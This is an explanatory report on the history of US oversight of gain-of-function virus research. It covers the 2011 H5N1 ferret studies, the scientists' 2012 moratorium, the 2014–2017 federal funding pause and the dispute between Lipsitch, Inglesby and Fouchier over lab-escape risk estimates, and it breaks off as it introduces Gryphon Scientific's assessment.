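# Gain-of-function research pauses and oversight as a precedent for restraining scientific risk to all humanity

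## What gain-of-function research is and how the dispute began

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Most of it is routine and harmless. The controversy concerns a small part of the field, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous, usually by making it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They do this to learn how such a pathogen might arise in nature and how to prepare for it. Critics fear that the altered pathogen could escape from the laboratory, or that someone could copy it, causing the kind of pandemic the experiment was meant to help prevent. The dispute became public in 2011, over two experiments with the bird flu virus H5N1. The United States funded both and has been revising its rules for such research ever since.

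### A broad term and a narrow dispute

A question-and-answer document from the U.S. Government (2014) defined gain of function as any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity. That definition covers a very large field. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) searched the biomedical literature from 2000 to mid-2022 and found about 7,000 papers in which researchers had strengthened or weakened a pathogen. Weakening is called "loss-of-function" research, which uses the same methods and often appears in the same study. Roughly a quarter of the papers concerned vaccines. In a typical case, a researcher adapts an influenza virus to infect mice so that a new antiviral drug can be tested in animals before any human takes it. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of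 medical research, initially identified 18 projects that the 2014 funding pause might affect.

The phrase "gain-of-function" itself causes some of the confusion. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, it is not strictly a scientific term and first emerged in policy debates about pathogens. Epstein (2025) says in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that its ambiguity complicated both policy and public debate for a decade. Schuerger and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot predict whether a given change will make a pathogen more or less harmful, which is a problem for any rule that asks them to declare the result in advance.

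Officials have therefore tried narrower terms. A potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and to cause serious illness or death. It becomes an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen when researchers have increased its transmissibility or virulence. A virus that circulates in nature does not count as enhanced, however deadly it is. The Congressional Research Service, in *Global Pandemics* (2025), warns that people use these terms interchangeably in public discussion, although their definitions differ. The newest term, "dangerous gain-of-function research", is broader. Officials were using it in 2025 under an executive order issued that May, and the definition in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers harm to farming and the economy as well as to human health.

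Other terms deal with misuse. Dual use research is research whose results could serve both good and malicious ends, which, taken literally, covers a great deal of biology. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the expert panel that advises the US government on these experiments, defined a smaller class called "dual use research of concern". This is life sciences research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm to public health, crops, animals or the environment. The class only partly overlaps with work on enhanced pathogens. It can include studies of toxins, which cannot start a pandemic, while an enhanced virus is dangerous even without malicious intent because it can escape by accident.

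Biosafety guards against accidental exposure or release, while biosecurity guards against theft and deliberate misuse. The 2026 policy extends biosecurity to information as well as physical samples. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for the most dangerous agents, which require the strictest containment. Nearly all the research that Schuerger and colleagues surveyed involved pathogens at levels 2 to 3. The levels determine how a laboratory must contain an experiment but don't address whether the experiment is worth doing.

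Most laboratory hazards endanger only the staff and perhaps the neighbours, but a virus that spreads easily through the air can travel from one laboratory to other countries. In 2014 the U.S. Government gave a similar reason for singling out influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It said these viruses could cause pandemics with serious national and global consequences. A grant from Washington or a permit for a laboratory in Rotterdam can therefore endanger people on other continents, who have no vote in either place and will probably never hear of the experiment. For this reason, a dispute among a few dozen influenza researchers bears on risk to all humanity.

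### The ferret experiments

In 2011 H5N1 was devastating bird populations. It had infected few people, probably through direct contact with birds, but more than half of the known patients had died. The virus did not pass from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, investigated the question. The virus had not spread through the air between mammals before, but both groups produced versions that spread this way between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model how influenza spreads among humans.

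Fouchier reported his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By then he had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

US officials asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts. The board could only advise and had no legal power over the authors or the journals. In December 2011 NIH (2011) announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methodological and other details that would let someone with harmful intent repeat the work. The board later described this advice as unprecedented in NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*. Its members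 had been unanimous. In their published explanation, they called the potential risk of public harm one of "unusually high magnitude", as CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *NSABB: Studies show how H5N1 can jump natural barrier*. The official worry at this stage was biosecurity, and CIDRAP noted that the explanation dealt mainly with bioterrorism and hardly mentioned laboratory accidents.

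Three months later the board reversed its position. The World Health Organization had convened a technical meeting in February 2012, where the two teams presented further data and clarified their findings. Both teams then revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific corrections.

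NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out both sides of the split. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets. They also expected the findings to help health authorities watch for dangerous strains in the field, and worried that other countries would see American redaction as withholding useful knowledge, which would damage cooperation on influenza. The six dissenters thought the altered viruses in Fouchier's manuscript appeared as pathogenic as the strain they came from, and considered the paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because H5N1 might evolve quite differently in nature and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

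So the two camps disagreed about how dangerous the virus was as much as about the value of openness. Outsiders could hardly judge who was right, because the board met in closed session and its evidence included non-public data and a classified security briefing. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had sponsored both studies, supported the decision to publish. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

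That argument came late, because the viruses already existed and redaction could not reduce the chance of an accident. The board said that someone should identify such problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready for publication. According to Epstein, the affair showed that the United States had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

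### The researchers' own moratorium

On 20 January 2012, while the board's first advice still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues from around the world announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would voluntarily pause some H5N1 research for 60 days. The pause covered any research that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and all experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. It did not cover other pathogens.

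The signatories did not concede that the work was unsafe. The journal's release, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison published as *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), refers to a "perceived fear" of escape and says the teams had minimised the risk of accidental release. It also says that nobody can test whether such a virus would pass between humans, which limits what anyone could conclude from the ferret experiments. The stated purpose of the pause was to give the researchers time to explain the benefits and governments time to discuss what to do. In an interview reported in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged a less lofty motive: he and the others who initiated the letter were concerned about a government move to stop the research.

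The researchers extended their 60-day pause to a year so that governments could review their safety and security conditions, and the reviews reached different conclusions. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that Canada's public health agency wanted level 4 containment for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between humans, while the Dutch advisory commission still considered an enhanced form of level 3 appropriate for the work at Erasmus. The three scientists argued that researchers with approval from their own governments and institutions should resume work.

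On 23 January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the moratorium over. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States and Japan were not yet among the countries that had met them, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Fouchier said that within weeks he would resume the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for American guidelines. Fouchier explained that the group had not waited for the US government because it was unclear how long it would take.

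Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He said that nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, and that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had taken part in the meetings held during the pause. *Nature* acknowledged the lack of an independent assessment in an editorial the same day, but said the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP and sat on the NSABB, wanted the research to continue and trusted both teams. But he warned that "all we have to do is be wrong once", and feared what would happen when less careful laboratories took up the published methods.

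As far as the record shows, the moratorium held. It was probably easy to keep, since few countries had laboratories doing such work and most of the people concerned could sign one letter. But the people who declared the pause also decided when its conditions were met, and they ended it before their largest funder had settled its own rules. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued a framework for funding certain H5N1 experiments on 21 February 2013, four weeks after the moratorium ended.

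### US decisions from 2012 to 2026

Epstein gives the dates of the federal decisions up to 2024, and The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026) gives the month of the executive order that followed.

- March 2012: The government adopts a policy for reviewing federally funded dual use research of concern.
- September 2014: The White House sets out how research institutions must oversee such work.
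- October 2014: The White House pauses new funding for selected gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- January 2017: The White House science office publishes guidance on how departments should review work with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.
- December 2017: HHS adopts the P3CO framework, its procedure for case-by-case review, and the pause ends for the research it funds.
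- May 2024: The White House issues a single policy for dual use research of concern and enhanced pathogens, due to take effect a year later.
- May 2025: President Donald Trump, by Executive Order 14292, suspends federally funded research that could prove to be dangerous gain-of-function research.
- July 2026: The U.S. Government replaces the 2024 policy, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and provides for an independent third-party review body for borderline proposals.

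## The 2014 funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The flu researchers had ended their own moratorium 21 months earlier, after deciding for themselves that they had done enough. This time the government, as funder, decided what would stop and what had to happen before it could resume. Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three.

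### Accidents at government laboratories

According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), none of the accidents that prompted the pause involved gain-of-function experiments. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that anthrax samples it had passed to lower-containment laboratories on its Atlanta campus might still contain live bacteria. CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs* reported that the agency was monitoring about 75 employees and giving them antibiotics. CDC later concluded that exposure to live anthrax was "extremely unlikely", in a statement reprinted in ISHN's *CDC Director releases after-action report on recent anthrax incident* (2014). On 1 July, six vials labelled as smallpox virus turned up in cardboard boxes in a cold storage room on the NIH campus, along with 321 other unclaimed vials. The room belonged to a Food and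 Drug Administration laboratory, and FDA (2016) published a review of the discovery.

CDC also had an accident with H5N1, the virus in the ferret experiments. In January 2014 one of its scientists contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu virus with H5N1, according to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014). In March CDC shipped the sample to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory, where chickens died in a way the milder virus could not explain. The poultry laboratory told the CDC team about the H5N1 on 23 May, but CDC's senior leadership did not hear of it until 9 July. The team leader had thought a report unnecessary because the virus had never left suitable containment. Door records showed that the scientist had spent at most 51 minutes on work that should have taken 90, and the scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon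 meeting. CDC knew of no human exposure, and it closed the laboratory.

In the H5N1 case, both laboratories handled the virus under the right containment and nobody fell ill. But defenders of the ferret experiments had relied on the precautions at well-run laboratories, and a leading laboratory had now made an ordinary mistake with a deadly virus, failed to notice it for four months and then delayed reporting it. CDC also regulates the biosecurity of other laboratories, as Shea (2014) pointed out in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a leading critic of the experiments, was worried about people, and later said of laboratory safety, "The engineering is not what I'm worried about."

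The accidents were probably not the only cause. In a *Nature* news story that appeared in Scientific American as *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, Sara Reardon wrote that the abrupt move seemed to be a response to renewed lobbying. Some lobbyists wanted the work suspended, while others wanted its risks assessed without interrupting it.

### What the pause covered

The government withheld new funding from projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make an influenza, SARS or MERS virus more pathogenic (better able to cause disease) or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. This test depended on the result a reasonable person would expect from the experiment, regardless of the researcher's purpose. The pause covered every influenza virus, including seasonal strains.

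Researchers could still study and test viruses as they occur in nature, unless the tests were likely to make a virus more dangerous. This exclusion protected surveillance, the routine work of collecting and analysing flu samples to see which strains are spreading. The U.S. Government also exempted computer modelling and experiments on isolated viral genes from the pause, because neither produces an infectious virus.

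The pause's effect on a laboratory depended on how it was funded. Federal agencies ordered their contractors to stop, but could only ask researchers with existing grants, and those with no federal money, to stop voluntarily. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out both new and continuation funding for covered work, so a grant-holder who refused would not have received the next instalment of a multi-year grant and could not have continued for long. Nothing compelled a laboratory with private or foreign money to comply, and the experiments remained legal.

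NIH continued to accept applications for the paused research. If reviewers spotted an experiment that might fall under the pause, they noted it but did not lower the proposal's score. Officials then discussed with the applicant whether the money could go to other experiments.

The U.S. Government also allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt a project from the pause by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Researchers first approached the agency's programme staff, who referred promising cases upwards. At NIH, the director made the final decision after consulting HHS, and NIH also notified the Executive Office of the President.

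### Projects stopped and projects released

The 18 projects that NIH first identified belonged to at least 14 institutions. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that paid for most such research, funded all 18. For scale, Shea noted that NIAID issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013.

The count soon changed. NIH had asked researchers to assess for themselves whether the pause applied to them, and some evidently read it more broadly than officials intended. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), NIAID official Dennis Dixon said that everyone who received the original letter had since received a second one explaining that surveillance and routine study of natural viruses could continue. When the pause ended in 2017, NIH director Francis Collins put the final count at 21 paused studies, 10 of which had eventually received funding through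 case-by-case exemptions (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*).

*NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported that by late December 2014 NIH had told some investigators they could resume work on MERS and influenza. NIH granted these exemptions on public health grounds. At a meeting in November, Dixon had said that the only exceptions he knew of were for public health, such as work on animal models for MERS and SARS. Researchers need an animal that falls ill with a disease before they can test treatments in it, and they may have to adapt the virus to the animal to make it ill. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told the same meeting that no animal model for MERS existed, although the disease was causing significant outbreaks in the Middle East.

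Other agencies concluded that the pause did not apply to their own research. An internal CDC board decided that it did not cover the agency's projects, which concerned vaccines and resistance to antiviral drugs. The Department of Agriculture decided the same about its bird flu research, because its experiments used poultry and the pause concerned mammals. Lipsitch questioned CDC's classification at the meeting, and a CDC official replied that the experiments he had in mind had already stopped. Both agencies may well have been right, but each had interpreted the rule for its own laboratories, and outsiders had few ways to check their decisions.

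Denison said that the pause affected few laboratories, but affected them significantly. Fouchier told WNYC that he had NIH-funded proposals on hold "for several years" (*NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*, 2017). Kawaoka's group spent part of the pause studying, without live virus, how bird flu adapts to mammals, and planned to propose the live-virus experiments once the pause ended. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues were in limbo and spent a great deal of time justifying their work. He also said it was unknown whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

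The pause also discouraged people it did not cover. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that studied the issue for NIH, told the NSABB in 2016 that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them. Samuel Stanley, the board's chairman, thought it might have put some young scientists off the field. These are the impressions of people close to the research, many with a stake in it, and none of them quantified the loss. But the effect sounds plausible, given how many questions officials had to answer about the pause's wording.

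### Three years of deliberation

The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three more for writing the policy.

On 22 October 2014, at its first meeting in two years, the NSABB was asked to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits of the research, and then to recommend how the government should evaluate individual proposals. In November its members voted 20 to 1 for a statement conveying scientists' concern that the pause could halt projects critical to public health, and urging the government to clarify the pause's scope and speed up exemptions.

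NIH then commissioned two studies for the board. Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits, following a framework that the board approved unanimously in May 2015. Michael Selgelid, an ethicist at Monash University, analysed the ethical questions. Gryphon's draft appeared in December 2015, and the full assessment was about 1,000 pages long. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held one public symposium early in the process and another in March 2016, where scientists and others could respond to the board's draft recommendations.

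The procedure was fairly open. The board held six public meetings before its final one, accepted comments from anyone and revised its draft extensively in response. But NIH administered the board and oversaw the contractors, as described in NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). NIH also paid for most of the disputed research, so it was managing an inquiry into work it funded.

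On 24 May 2016 the board unanimously approved its report. The board found that only a small part of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that existing policies did not cover all of that part. It called this part "gain-of-function research of concern" and defined it as work that could be expected to create a potential pandemic pathogen. It recommended that a panel with varied expertise review such proposals before a department funded them, and that government and institutions monitor the work afterwards.

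The board set out eight principles for these decisions. Among other things, reviewers should ask whether the pathogen could arise in nature, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the benefits to society justified the risk. The board accepted that some studies should not take place because their potential benefits did not justify the danger. It considered naming types of experiment to ban but decided against it because it thought general principles would adapt better to research nobody had yet proposed.

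The board wanted the government to consider ways of overseeing all such research in the United States or by American companies, including work done without federal funding. It also proposed a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents, and members added near misses at the final meeting. A White House official reminded them that their advice was not binding and that some of it would be harder to turn into policy than the rest.

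In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House science office issued its review guidance to departments. NIH kept the pause in place until 19 December 2017, when HHS adopted its own procedure, the P3CO framework.

The expert advice had taken 19 months instead of six, and turning it into a working policy took almost as long, instead of the planned three months. Because the government had tied the end of the pause to an event and not a date, the restriction could not lapse while officials were still arguing over its replacement. But this also left researchers waiting without a deadline. At the end of the May 2016 meeting, Stanley had urged the government to move as quickly as possible.

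The exit condition also let the pause end once a policy existed, even if no one had seen it work. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said he would have preferred to see the new framework in operation before the pause ended. Collins didn't think the change was very large. He called the framework "just a way of regularizing the process", since NIH had been assessing and funding some of these experiments throughout the pause.

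### Why the pause was possible, and whom it satisfied

Federal funding moratoria were relatively uncommon. Shea observed that when officials worried after 2001 that malicious actors might misuse biological research, they had issued guidance and mostly left institutions to review their own projects. The gain-of-function pause was much blunter, and several circumstances made it feasible. NIAID was the main funder, so it could find the relevant projects in its own files and write to the people in charge. The few laboratories involved depended on its money. Because the government was only withholding its own funds, it did not have to prohibit anything or inspect anyone. A way to exempt urgent research and the promise of a new policy probably made the pause easier to accept. Kawaoka, for one, said at the outset that he would comply once he knew which of his projects it affected.

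Many microbiologists thought the pause covered too much research. Arturo Casadevall, then at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, called it "a knee-jerk reaction" and said there was no real evidence that the experiments were so risky. He also objected to the wording. Viruses mutate constantly, and he thought it was hard to say how much a scientist could deliberately change one before having to "reasonably anticipate" that it would become more dangerous. Officials answered that they would decide this grant by grant, which gave researchers little guidance for planning the next year's work.

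The board's later analysis partly supports this complaint. The board judged that three kinds of work did not generally carry significant risk: adapting human viruses to laboratory animals, improving the growth of weakened vaccine strains, and running the immune-evasion studies commonly used to choose flu vaccines. The wording of the pause could cover some of this work, and animal-model projects were among the first to win exemptions. However, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon told the board that its draft's treatment of immune evasion did not fit well with his firm's findings on relative risk.

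Critics of the research thought the pause allowed too much work to continue. It covered only three kinds of virus and left out Ebola, which was then spreading in West Africa. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, thought scientists could make a case for engineering a more dangerous Ebola virus to learn how it might evolve, and he wanted guidelines in place before anyone proposed it. The announcement allowed for adding other pathogens later, but a White House spokesperson said there were no plans to add Ebola. Nearly half the paused studies eventually received exemptions and went ahead. Lipsitch, who had welcomed the pause as "common sense", argued in 2017 that a moratorium should also cover privately funded research.

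Both criticisms can be right, because the pause covered experiments expected to make one of the listed viruses worse. It could cover work that made a mild flu strain slightly more harmful to mice, but not work that made an unlisted virus capable of causing a pandemic. The board's 2016 definition was based instead on how dangerous the resulting pathogen would be to people, whatever virus the scientist started with. That was a better boundary, but it still depended on someone predicting the result before the experiment, and the researcher and institution proposing the work would be the first to judge.

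The pause could do little about research the government did not fund. Shea warned in 2014 that researchers might leave the field or that the experiments might move to countries with fewer restrictions, and WNYC reported in 2017 that some scientists had wondered about this as the moratorium continued. Neither cited a case of it happening. The pause also did not address the carelessness that had prompted it. CDC responded to its own accidents by appointing a director of laboratory safety and reviewing procedures in its high-containment laboratories, measures unrelated to gain-of-function funding.

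## How the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic was estimated

The officials who announced the 2014 pause had no agreed estimate of how likely the experiments were to start a pandemic. Within about three months, scientists on opposite sides of the dispute had published two estimates. Both used the same simple formula and started from the same federal accident reports, but one was about 40 million times higher than the other.

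### The formula and its data

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, produced the higher estimate. They supported the pause and offered their calculation as an illustration of what a full assessment should do. Risk analysts define risk as probability times consequence. For a laboratory-caused pandemic the probability has two parts, so the formula has three terms:

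Expected deaths per laboratory-year = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads widely × deaths if it does

The first term is the rate at which staff catch the pathogens they work with. CDC collects reports of accidents with "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most closely. From 2004 to 2010, these reports included four infections in level 3 laboratories, over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). That gives about 0.002 infections per laboratory-year, or one every 500 laboratory-years. The true rate at level 3 was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4. NIAID's level 3 laboratories recorded three infections in 634,500 working hours between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work by one person.

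The second term is the chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak that health authorities cannot contain. There have been too few escapes to measure this directly, so the figures come from models. One simulation of a laboratory worker infected with a transmissible flu virus gave a chance of 10 to 20%. Simpler models, in which each patient infects a random number of others and the outbreak either dies out or keeps growing, gave chances from 5 to 60%.

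Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated deaths by multiplying a world population of 7 billion by the share of people infected in past flu pandemics (24 to 38%) and by the case-fatality ratio, the proportion of infected people who die. They used ratios from 1%, for a much weakened virus, to 60%, roughly the death rate among known human H5N1 cases.

They estimated that each laboratory-year carried a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic and between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Their published figure of 2 million deaths for the smallest pandemic doesn't fit their other numbers, because infecting 24% of 7 billion people at 1% fatality would kill about 17 million. The figure is probably a slip for 20 million, since a 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths gives their lower estimate of 2,000 expected deaths.

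Lipsitch and Inglesby also listed reasons their estimate might be too high or too low. Most of these experiments take place under stricter precautions than ordinary biosafety level 3, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the accident rate comes from American laboratories, and the work could expand to countries with weaker standards.

### Ten laboratories over ten years

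A small annual risk at each laboratory adds up over many laboratories and years. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered a moderate programme of ten laboratories working for a decade, or 100 laboratory-years. At 0.002 infections per laboratory-year, the chance of no infections over the whole programme is 0.998^100, or about 82%. The chance of at least one infection is therefore about 18%, which they described as "nearly 20%".

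They gave no death toll, but one can be calculated using values that Lipsitch and Inglesby published later that year. The expected number of infections over the programme's decade is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. If one infection in ten spreads widely, the minimum that Lipsitch and Galvani cited from the simulation, the chance of a pandemic is about 2%. Multiplied by the 17 million deaths in the smallest pandemic, this gives about 340,000 expected deaths. If the virus infected the same share of people but killed 60% of them, the pandemic would kill about 1 billion and the expected toll would be about 20 million. The sixtyfold difference comes entirely from the fatality rate, which nobody can know for a virus that does not yet exist.

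### Fouchier's estimate and the reply

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, Fouchier argued that historical averages are a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory designed for these experiments. At Erasmus, staff handled the viruses only inside airtight cabinets and worked in pairs with the animals. Staff had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any possible exposure.

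He adjusted the first two terms of the formula for these precautions. Laboratories at all levels had reported 11 infections to CDC in 70,000 person-years of access to the laboratories. None involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses as less than one in 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for the physical barriers, training and working in pairs, by about three for vaccination and by five for prompt treatment. For the ten people with access to his facility, that meant less than one infection in a million years.

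Fouchier then divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, and by another 100 because quarantine would limit the worker to at most one contact instead of about 100. He halved the result because the altered viruses spread less well between ferrets than human flu does. By this calculation, an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier compared this with the Earth's age of 5 billion years and called the risk negligible.

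Lipsitch and Inglesby responded to each factor in Fouchier's estimate on the same day, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. The table compares his figures for a ten-person laboratory with their original estimate.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, per person with access | about 14 | He left out bacterial infections but kept the time spent working on bacteria |
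| Extra precautions at Erasmus | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | about 3 | Past infection rates already reflect vaccination for many pathogens |
| Prompt antiviral treatment | 5 | Past rates already reflect prompt treatment too |
| Less virus given off by an infected worker | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | It works only if someone notices the exposure in time |
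| Weaker spread among people | 2 | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

The first four adjustments lower the estimated probability of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and the other three lower the estimated probability that it spreads widely by a factor of 20,000. Together they account for the whole 40-million-fold gap. Fouchier also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, partly because mild cases of H5N1 go unrecorded, but he did not propose another figure.

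Lipsitch and Inglesby also raised a statistical objection. If an event has not happened in n years of observation, the usual 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate runs from zero to 3/n, so the rate could be higher than 1/n. The absence of recorded viral infections therefore allows a higher rate than Fouchier assumed.

Multiplying the reductions together is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Treatment and quarantine do not, because both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, even perfect quarantine cannot reduce the overall chance of spread by more than a factor of ten. In the CDC accidents of 2014, staff had moved dangerous material out of the laboratory believing it was safe, and precautions in the first laboratory could not protect people in the next.

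If viruses altered to spread among ferrets are unlikely to spread among people, the experiments are safer, but they also reveal less about which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false.

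In April, Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, accepted three of the objections. He agreed that his factor of ten for extra precautions needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. He still thought the critics had ignored the precautions and exaggerated the death toll.

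He was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average, and his critics agreed that a risk assessment should partly reflect its precautions. But an estimate of once in 33 billion years requires near-certainty about how people behave after a mistake, and no laboratory has enough records to justify that certainty.

### The accident record

US laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Only 11 infections resulted, the same ones Fouchier counted, and none was fatal or spread to anyone else.

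The international record is less reassuring. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. The SARS virus infected laboratory researchers in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003, after the natural epidemic had ended, and in Beijing in 2004. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory. Nine people fell ill and one died before health officials contained the outbreak. They might not have contained an influenza outbreak, since nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible flu virus once it was widespread.

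The largest suspected escape is the H1N1 influenza that appeared in 1977 and circulated until 2009. Lipsitch and Galvani wrote that it probably came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened. He added that researchers at the time had limited containment and were testing both weakened and natural flu strains on people. If a vaccine trial caused the epidemic, research would still be to blame, but the case would be poor evidence of how often modern biosafety level 3 laboratories fail.

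Accidents continued after the pause began. In December 2014, a mix-up between live and inactivated samples may have exposed a CDC technician to Ebola. In 2015, the Department of Defense investigated its own accidental shipments of live anthrax.

All these counts are probably too low. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered under-reporting "the rule rather than the exception" worldwide, partly because many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood for infections without symptoms. They added that an earlier review of biosafety had singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for inadequate surveillance and reporting.

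Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) complained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the United States had no comprehensive system for tracking laboratory accidents and near misses. Nobody seemed to know how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Institutions hesitated to share information because they feared that thorough reporting would make them look unsafe. Ritterson and Casagrande contrasted this with aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline had a near miss from the same cause and warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a no-fault reporting system, and the accident rate has since fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level, although reporting may not be the only reason. The NSABB had recommended a similar database for laboratories, but the White House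 guidance of January 2017 did not provide for one.

Fouchier emphasised that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded laboratory infection. But by his own account, just over a handful of laboratories had done such work with bird flu. Six laboratories over ten years would make 60 laboratory-years, and by the 3/n rule, no infections in that time is consistent with an infection rate as high as 5% per laboratory-year, 25 times the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used. The record is therefore too short to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

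The number of laboratories could also grow. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) noted that 22 virologists had announced their interest in making H7N9, another bird flu virus, transmissible between mammals. At the time, no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

### Gryphon's relative estimates

NIH paid Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for its assessment of risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. For the accident analysis, Gryphon used the same three terms as the earlier estimates but modelled each in much more detail.

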